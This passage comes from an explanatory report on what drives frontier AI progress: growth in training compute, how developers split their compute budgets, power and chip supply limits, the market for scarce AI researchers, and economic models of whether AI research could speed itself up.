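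The evidence for this exponent is limited. It comes from 30 data points, most with horizons inferred from other benchmarks. The gains also flattened for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained the large and small Llama models on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient use of compute for the large ones. Correcting for this improved the fit, but the paper doesn't treat the result as decisive.

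### Why training compute grows fivefold a year

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's rates for cost and chip performance roughly account for this:

growth in training compute ≈ growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

5.2 ≈ 3.5 × 1.49

Longer training runs also add compute. They cost more as well, because the developer occupies the chips for longer, so the 3.5 probably includes them already. Their contribution is easier to see by starting with the hardware. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gives these estimates for the largest training systems:

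| Year | Chips | Operations per second | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 Nvidia A100s | 7.2 × 10^18 | GPT-4 |
| 2024 | about 100,000 Nvidia H100s | 1 × 10^20 | GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 |
| 2026 (planned) | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | OpenAI's Abilene site |

That is growth of about 3.55-fold a year in hardware alone. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Multiplying the two gives 5.0. The match is partly luck, because the estimates cover different years, but it suggests that longer runs have made a real difference.

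Epoch thinks training runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. If GPT-4.5's run took 90 to 165 days, growth of 1.4-fold a year would bring runs to a full year between early 2027 and late 2028. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

If spending on training stayed flat, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.49-fold a year. It would then double every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of 17 months. With the exponent of 0.454, fivefold growth in compute roughly doubles the time horizon in a year, while 1.49-fold growth lengthens it by about 20%. Neither estimate includes improvements in methods.

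A flat budget for buying chips would be less severe, because a company can keep using the chips it already has. Suppose a company starts with none and spends the same amount every year. Its computing capacity grows 2.5-fold in the second year, 1.9-fold in the third and 1.7-fold in the fourth, and annual growth then falls gradually towards 1.49-fold. After the budget stopped growing, progress would slow over several years rather than stop.

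The 1.49 figure averages uneven gains. Performance per dollar barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Better chips don't necessarily make compute cheaper for companies that rent it. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year because supply was tight.

### How developers divide their compute

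The final training run that produces a released model costs much less than a year's research. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. Anthropic spent almost 18 times that on compute in the first half of 2026.

| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
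| Total, including infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |

On these figures, the share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds, even as revenue grew 14-fold. That share is a press estimate. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to training, research and serving customers.

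Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They also seem to leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch had to guess how OpenAI's accountants had spread out $1 billion of research costs, but research and training would still account for most of the spending under other reasonable guesses.

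Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and other research. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or 9.6%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their accounts before going public. The rest of the spending covers tests of new ideas at different scales, text that models generate for training other models, and models that the companies never release. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

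If a leading developer uses most of its research compute to find out what works, a follower may be able to copy the result with much less. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this explanation, since a follower needs fewer experiments of its own. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

Research teams also compete for compute within their own company. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, according to Mint.

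Research could also lose compute to customers. In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported an estimate that the world's capacity to generate text with AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Serving more customers brings in revenue straight away, whereas research may not do so until the next model. So far, though, Anthropic appears to have protected the share of its compute that goes to research.

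### Better models from less training compute

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many tasks, including coding and search. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI finding a more productive use for post-training. Earlier models typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From September 2024, new techniques taught models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch estimates that with these techniques, a model could perform as well after about a tenth of the pretraining.

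In a rough example from Epoch, a developer once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training to reach a given level of performance. With the new techniques, it could reach the same level with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, so the final run would cost about a ninth as much.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training problems and time. Anthropic was already ahead in coding, and Epoch thinks this pressure is why OpenAI chose the smaller model.

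GPT-5 still depended on heavy spending. OpenAI's compute budget for research and training was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So although GPT-5 is good evidence that a larger final training run doesn't always produce a better model, it does little to show that a developer can make progress on a smaller research budget.

In other models, too, the size of the final training run is only loosely connected to quality. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while Meta's larger Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly beat its rivals. Epoch expected the next GPT generation to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training had grown quickly from a small base and could not keep up that pace. This is difficult to check because Epoch has little data on the training compute of closed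 frontier models since early 2025. The lack of data also makes the fivefold trend less certain for recent years.

Whitfill and colleagues' exponent implies that METR's time horizon would have doubled about every 11 months if training compute alone had grown fivefold a year. It actually doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By this rough estimate, larger training runs explain roughly three-fifths of the growth, and better methods explain the rest.

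The faster progress since then is harder to attribute to larger runs. A doubling every four months would require effective compute to grow almost 100-fold a year. With training compute growing fivefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of about 20. Perhaps they did, or perhaps the old exponent no longer applies to models that use more compute on reasoning. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. Spending let developers explore reasoning models, but the shift to these models seems to have mattered more than any change in how fast training runs grew.

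### What a compute slowdown would do

Compute pays for the experiments that lead to better methods, so a slowdown could reduce progress twice: developers would train smaller models than they otherwise would, and they would discover fewer improvements. Whitfill and colleagues built a model of both effects. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, E compute for experiments and A algorithmic efficiency. The model begins with two assumptions:

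Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

In the first expression, the horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, experiments (E) improve algorithmic efficiency (A). β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. Dividing the second expression by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, in which case efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of E.

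If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate, the result is:

growth in time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth in research compute

The exponent linking effective compute to the horizon, γ, is about 0.454 in the paper's data. Halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The paper then applies the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. It converts dollars into computing operations by reversing the method that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) used to estimate the cost of past training runs. The projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. In the forecast, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% success, they reach it seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

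Delays are longest for long tasks and high reliability because more of the progress these require comes after the slowdown begins. If the benefit of extra compute also shrinks at larger scales, the estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success rises from two years to seven.

Their most disputable assumption is that experiments are limited by compute and not by the supply of researchers, human or artificial. Because better methods depend on compute in the model, nearly all progress is attributed to spending. When they assumed that human researchers mattered too and kept growing in number, halving compute growth reduced growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not model AI systems taking over enough research to speed up progress without more compute. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a milder effect, in which compute limits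 slow growth somewhat and more work on algorithms makes up for part of the slowdown.

The forecast's dates already look too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and a working month is about 166 hours. At one doubling every four months, models would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but the example shows that the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on when it starts.

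There are two main reasons to expect growth in compute to slow eventually. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see results from one round of spending before paying for the next. Each round also takes longer as the projects get larger.

The other reason is that the leading developers are running out of compute to take over from everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both companies' compute quadrupled every year while the total tripled, a combined share of 20% would rise to 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Soon afterwards they could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch calculates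 that sustaining fourfold growth at that point would require capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page in November 2026. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly when the companies can no longer sustain this growth. Chips will keep improving, and companies can train new models with the compute they already have.

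### Power, memory and late delivery

Epoch concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Sites with enough electricity are harder to find quickly than funding. A suitable site needs a large grid connection, completed studies of its effect on the grid, permits and electrical equipment. For part of its expansion, Anthropic is relying on five sites that together can supply 1.43 gigawatts to computing equipment. The sites come from several developers, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for one company to prepare them all.

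Regulators are looking at the delays and who pays for them. On June 18, 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, International Business Times UK reported. Better rules could shorten the wait, but new power lines and generators would still take time to build.

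The largest data centres are growing too slowly to support fivefold growth in training compute on their own. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre, with capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the capacity of the largest site will have grown only about 2.2-fold a year. Developers can also spread a training run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

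The supply of training data appears to leave more room for larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that by 2030 there would be enough data for a run of at least 6 × 10^28 operations. That is about 120 times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch knows of.

Chip production in 2025 was limited mainly by shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into a single unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Making more processors would have helped little without more of both. When a part is scarce, extra spending can push up its price long before factories produce more of it. Amazon's 2026 budget, for example, rose mainly because memory became more expensive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that some capital expenditure goes to leases and power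 contracts for future capacity, or to maintaining existing systems. Spending can therefore rise much faster than the compute available to researchers.

Capacity can also arrive late after a developer has secured the money, chips and site. Anthropic's contracts with two cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, help protect it from paying for chips it can't use. Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can end most of the $41.3 billion Lambda agreement if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the building in time. But a delay would still force Anthropic to postpone experiments or rent replacement compute at short notice, usually at a higher price.

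## Why a small group of researchers is so sought after, and where they work

Thousands of people know how to train an AI model, and published papers describe most of the basic methods. Far fewer have trained one on tens of thousands of chips at once. Frontier developers compete hardest for those people because the experience is difficult to get outside such companies.

### What these researchers know

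A team that has built a frontier model knows which training data it threw away, which experiments failed to improve the model, and what it would change next time. Papers and code contain only part of this knowledge, as Segye Ilbo's *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전* explains. Developers also have good reason to keep their failures private, since a rival that heard about a failed experiment could avoid repeating it.

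Knowing what fails is valuable because developers spend most of their research budgets on experiments rather than final training runs. Suppose a company spends $12 billion a year on research compute, roughly Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026. A researcher whose judgment makes that compute 1% more productive is worth about $120 million a year. No employer can measure one person's contribution that precisely, but the example shows why a company might offer someone tens of millions of dollars.

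Aaron Sines of the recruitment firm Razoroo estimates that 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can both build a large general-purpose model and put it into service. Recruiters benefit when employers believe that talent is scarce, but the group is clearly a small part of the field. According to NetEase, a Chinese report on research trends counts more than 63,000 AI researchers in the United States and about 52,000 in China. Even 2,000 people would equal less than 2% of the two countries' combined total.

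AI workers in general are also scarce. Bain expects American employers to need more than 1.3 million of them in 2027 and to find fewer than 645,000. Universities can help fill those jobs by training more graduates, but they can't quickly produce people with frontier experience, because that takes time at one of the few companies that do large training runs.

### Meta's recruitment in 2025

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began personally contacting researchers about a new laboratory for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The following month he told investors that small teams of exceptional people were best for frontier research. He argued that superintelligence research needs the smallest group that can keep the whole system in their heads, whereas hundreds or thousands of employees can improve different parts of Instagram at once.

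On June 12, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, for a 49% stake. Scale AI stayed independent, but its co-founder Alexandr Wang and some of its staff went to Meta, where Wang became chief AI officer. By June 28, eight OpenAI researchers had reportedly agreed to join Meta too. They included Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and three who had set up the company's Zurich office. Meta launched the laboratory on June 30.

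The size of Meta's offers is disputed. Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million and even larger annual pay. People at Meta replied that presenting such sums as typical was an exaggeration. Lucas Beyer, one of the Zurich researchers, said he had not received a $100 million signing bonus. Altman could have been right about a few offers even if most were much lower, but he had an interest in making Meta look desperate.

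The largest reported package for a named person went to Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built Apple's AI models. He accepted an offer from Meta reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years, well above the pay of any Apple executive except chief executive Tim Cook. Packages like this usually pay out over time, partly in shares, so the headline figure isn't a year's salary.

### Buying a company for its staff

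A technology company can also hire a whole team by buying the team's employer. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company less than a year old with no product. It consisted of Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The year before, they had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, the model that set off the boom in deep learning. Segye Ilbo's *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로* describes the auction for their company, in which bids reached $44 million.

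More recent deals often leave the smaller company in place. The buyer takes a minority stake, as Meta did with Scale AI, or licenses its technology, and then hires the people it wants.

Noam Shazeer returned to Google through such a licence. He had joined the company in 2000 and in 2017 helped write the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. He left in 2021 after Google decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology, in a deal that also brought back Shazeer and several of his colleagues. His return was a key reason for the deal, according to Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. But the price also covered the licence and the other researchers, so it doesn't show how much Google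 was willing to pay for Shazeer alone.

Google made Noam Shazeer a co-leader of Gemini, and he has received much of the credit for helping it catch up with ChatGPT, according to The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, where he would work on methods for building models (Chang, 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*). Days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic without giving a reason, Hindustan Times reports.

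### When compute matters more than pay

Shazeer's team had its compute cut shortly before he left, which suggests that compute was part of his reason for leaving, but he has not said so in his public statements about the move.

A high salary can't make up for a lack of compute. Even a researcher earning $50 million a year would need about ten years' pay to fund one training run the size of Grok 4's. Researchers whose ideas work only at large scale therefore need an employer's chips to test them, and the results affect their reputation and future pay. A rich company that gives most of its chips to another project may lose researchers to a company that pays less but offers them more compute.

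Hinton and his students could probably have sold DNNresearch for more than $44 million, but they stopped the auction because they wanted to continue their research at Google. Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning and colleagues at Stanford say universities now struggle to bring together the engineers, data and compute that frontier research needs. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index.

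### Forty-two thousand careers

The best evidence on the move from universities to companies comes from economists at the University of Chicago, the US Census Bureau and the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They linked a database of academic papers to confidential employment records, so they could keep following people who had stopped publishing. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published more in AI or a closely related field than in any other.

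The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Pay at the top grew much faster in companies than in universities:

| Annual earnings of the top 1%, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

The industry figures are probably too low, because they leave out unexercised stock options and gains on shares people already owned.

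Young researchers increasingly chose large, established companies. After 2017, the year of the transformer paper, the share of university researchers under 40 who left each year for a company at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The share leaving for younger or smaller companies stayed at 2.6%.

To see how a move changed people's work, the study compared researchers who left for industry with others who moved from one university to another. Both groups had decided to change jobs, which makes the comparison fairer than one with people who stayed put. The study matched them by field, age and year, and followed their output from three years before the move to three years after it. For papers and patents, it estimated a coefficient β that converts into a percentage change:

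change = exp(β) − 1

After researchers went to industry, they published about 65% fewer papers and produced 530% more patents. However, their chance of producing any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while their chance of publishing any paper fell by 30 points. They also earned 63% more than researchers who changed universities.

### What the study can say about causes

The two groups had similar trends in output before they moved, which makes it more plausible that the change of employer caused the fall in papers. But people chose where to go, and someone who was tired of writing papers might have taken a company job for that reason and would have published less wherever they worked.

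The study provides weaker evidence on why researchers left. Top industry pay rose sharply around the time of AlexNet, and moves to large companies increased after the transformer paper. Companies also built up far more compute and data than universities had over the same years, so the study can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of compute.

"Industry" in the study means any employer outside higher education. Researchers over 45 who left universities, for example, often went into health care, which has little to do with frontier models. The data also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and the largest pay offers. The study therefore shows a long movement of researchers out of American universities, but it does not show how many people now work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

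In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) offer stronger evidence on how companies choose researchers. They studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted papers to a leading AI conference between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes its reviews, so they could compare accepted authors with rejected ones whose papers had similar ratings. This comparison is useful because acceptance is partly luck for papers near the borderline.

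An accepted paper raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and recent graduates in temporary research posts. Companies evidently use public papers to find good researchers early, even though the people they hire publish less afterward.

### Employers and countries

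No single employer dominates AI research as a whole. The Chinese report counts 2,569 AI researchers at Google and 2,461 at Microsoft, each about 4% of the American total. Stanford and MIT have nearly as many. In China, the largest employer is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 3,453, while Tencent has 992 and Alibaba 633, according to *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025). Concentration must be much higher among people with frontier experience, because only a few companies do the largest training runs, but there is no public count of where those people work.

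Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, has the most useful figures by country. It sampled more than 10,000 authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and compared them with an earlier sample. It treated the country where each author earned their first degree as their country of origin.

| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
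| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| From China | about 46% | 57% |
| Authors from China who work in China | 57% | 69% |

In 2025, about 39% of authors both came from China and worked there (the last two rows combined). That is nearly all of the 41% who worked in China, so the country's gain comes more from keeping its own graduates than from attracting foreigners. Tighter American visa rules and a strong Chinese job market probably both helped.

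By Carnegie's count, the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025, while China had a net loss of 1,729. Researchers who settle in America also tend to stay. An earlier Carnegie study followed a group of leading Chinese researchers in the United States and found that 87% had continued to work there, according to Fortune (2025).

Conference papers are only a rough guide to who can build a frontier model. Google led Carnegie's 2022 ranking of institutions, but Peking University had replaced it by 2025, perhaps partly because companies were publishing less. Rankings also depend on the counting method. KrASIA reports another group's figures for the same conference, which put Tsinghua University first and Google second. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) shows, for a 2026 AI conference, that dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions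 can also change the order.

Estimates of the total number of researchers differ even more. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites the research-data company Digital Science's claim that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The Chinese report counts fewer researchers in China than in the United States alone. The two sources probably use very different definitions of an AI researcher, so neither total is much use for understanding the frontier.

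### Moving between a few companies

A field can be highly concentrated even when people change jobs often. If 100 researchers move among five companies, those five still employ all 100. Concentration falls only when people leave for new companies, universities or public institutes.

More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's large internet companies over the past year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which relays reporting by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's large models, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Others started businesses, mostly to build products such as AI agents and video tools rather than general-purpose models. A recruiter quoted in the report thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy spending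 on pretraining. People may therefore spread out across the economy while frontier work stays in a few companies.

Competition has raised pay there too. Recruiters say that core specialists with three to five years of experience at ByteDance Seed, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, routinely get at least 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) a year in cash and shares. They say a rival would have to offer at least 20 million yuan to attract a senior DeepSeek researcher.

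### Whether concentration speeds up progress

A small team of experienced people can often spot a bad experiment before it uses a month of compute, and its members spend less time explaining the system to one another. Zuckerberg's argument for small teams is reasonable, but he made it while spending billions of dollars on one, and it needs evidence beyond his own confidence. Gemini's improvement under Shazeer fits the argument, though Google also had enormous amounts of compute and many other researchers.

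Researchers who move between companies can speed up the field by spreading knowledge. The old employer loses the researcher's work, but the colleagues who stay still know the methods they developed together, so both companies can now use them. Bansal's experience with o1 could have helped Meta avoid some expensive mistakes in building reasoning models. Outsiders can't tell how much time it saved, if any, because neither company has published the experiments that would show it.

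DeepSeek shows that a company does not have to hire from its rivals. It built a strong team mostly from people who had not worked at the leading American companies. Nearly all the researchers behind its five main papers studied or trained in China, according to a Hoover Institution report described by Fortune (2026). About a quarter had studied in the United States, and most of those had returned to China, bringing some knowledge with them. Recruiters report that very few of DeepSeek's core staff have left.

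Recruitment can also slow the company that loses people. Pang's departure from Apple led to others, and about a dozen important researchers and engineers left the company's AI groups in 2025. Pang's own team had only 50 to 60 people. Apple had to replace him and add a layer of managers, and in December it announced a new AI chief. At OpenAI, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that he, Altman and other leaders were talking around the clock to employees with offers from Meta, which left them less time for research.

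Secrecy is probably the larger harm to people outside the leading companies. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined one of the six companies were publishing about 57% fewer papers five years later than those who took permanent-track university jobs. They roughly estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year and nearly 2,000 in other areas of computer science. The estimate could be too high if people wrote unusually many papers to attract a company and would have slowed down anyway. It could also be too low, because those who joined companies had been increasing their output faster before they moved.

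The work they do publish is often influential. Researchers who joined the large companies produced more highly cited AI papers, but fewer highly cited papers in other areas. Earlier research that Miserocchi and colleagues review found a similar trade-off between novel work, which university researchers produce more often, and citations, which industry papers receive more of. *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026), a bb.lv column by the economists behind the Census study, argues that large companies tend to make gradual improvements to technology they already sell. If that is right, hiring so many researchers could speed up progress with current methods but delay the discovery of better ones.

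Universities also lose teachers when technology companies hire AI professors away. Gofman and Jin found that fewer of those professors' students then started companies. That effect takes years to appear and would not show up in the release dates of current models.

Despite these drawbacks, concentration probably speeds up the leading companies over the next year or two, because it brings good researchers together with large amounts of compute. Whether it speeds up the whole field over a decade is much less certain, and no study has measured the net effect on frontier models.

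A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period, but California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, does not enforce most of them. A researcher can therefore leave one developer and start at another almost immediately, though trade-secret law still forbids taking confidential documents or code.

Stricter rules might slow the spread of methods, but they could also drive researchers away. *Regional disadvantage?*, a 2015 study by Marx, Singh and Fleming cited by Akcigit and colleagues, examined what happened after Michigan accidentally made non-competes enforceable in the 1980s. Inventors, especially those with the most influential work, became more likely to leave for states that did not enforce them. The study covers inventors in general and predates modern AI, but frontier researchers have even more employers willing to help them move.

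## How researchers, experiments and AI systems combine to produce new methods

A frontier developer pays for researchers and for the compute they use in experiments, and gets better ways to train models. A shortage of one input hurts less if the developer can make up for it with the other. For example, a company short of chips might have its researchers design fewer but better experiments. Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that relates the quantities of inputs to the quantity of output.

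### Research effort as a formula

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this production function for AI research:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The first line gives the speed at which methods improve. The second combines the two inputs into a single amount of research effort, F.

- A is the quality of the developer's algorithms.
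- K is research compute and L is research labour.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes and one can largely replace the other. Below 1, they are complements and each needs the other. At exactly 1, F becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).
- λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort when many people work at once.
- φ describes how past progress affects new progress. Below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.
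- θ scales the productivity of the whole process.

Suppose a developer has one unit of each input and γ is 0.5, so its research effort is 1. If it doubles its researchers without buying any chips, its effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √2)² = 1.46 when σ is 2, but only to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2) = 1.33 when σ is 0.5.

A company hiring at an ordinary speed might never notice the difference between a 46% and a 33% increase in research effort. But if AI systems could do researchers' work, labour might grow a thousandfold. Effort would then rise to 266 times its starting level if labour and computing power are substitutes, but to just under twice that level if they are complements. In the second case, no amount of labour could more than double effort, because the supply of chips would limit it.

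### Four developers, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data cover 27 company-years. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the size of the companies' response should show how easily they can swap one for the other:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The companies bought far more compute per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ. On this evidence, compute and researchers are close substitutes.

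The second version of the model uses the number of experiments a developer can run instead of raw compute. Some ideas need a test near the size of the latest model, and those tests need more compute as models grow. A developer with ten times the research compute and models ten times as large can run no more of these tests than before. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

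Whether σ is above or below 1 matters a great deal once AI can completely replace a human researcher. Better algorithms would then let a developer run more artificial researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. If σ is above 1, growth could become explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone would have to be greater than 1. But with φ that high, a fixed team of humans could have set off explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

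Neither estimate is strong. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and some of the wages come from job adverts. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it effectively fixes the number of experiments in advance. The first version has better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

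*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. A developer could learn more by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so the paper also suggests asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

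### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is also hard to measure. Researchers usually work out how much of the improvement in models comes from extra compute and credit the rest to better methods. This means they also credit methods with gains from other sources, such as better training data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given accuracy at predicting text falls about threefold a year. This is the best-known estimate, and it does not include improvements in post-training.

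Estimates based on benchmark scores include gains from post-training and tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite two other estimates for the whole training process, of 3.5-fold and tenfold. The range is wide partly because compute figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

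Once a frontier model exists, the compute needed to match it falls by an estimated 16- to 60-fold a year. This rate measures catching up by followers, who can copy methods that already work and sometimes train on the leader's outputs.

If a training run costs $100 million today and chip prices stay the same, a developer could match its result a year later for about $33 million at the threefold rate, $17 million at the sixfold rate and $10 million at the tenfold rate. The catch-up estimates imply a cost of $2–6 million.

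### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that better methods often don't help small and large training runs equally. They estimate progress in pretraining at about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, so a single yearly figure doesn't apply to both. Much of the difference comes from two changes that helped large models most: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text.

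Developers at the frontier therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than small laboratories did. If this pattern continues, limits on compute would make new methods less useful and harder to discover, because researchers could not run the tests that reveal their value.

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for a related effect, a change in how steeply performance improves with scale, and found it negligible. Cunningham and colleagues consider the newer evidence conclusive about the past but offer a less pessimistic view of the future. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small runs, as university laboratories already do.

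### AI systems as a third input

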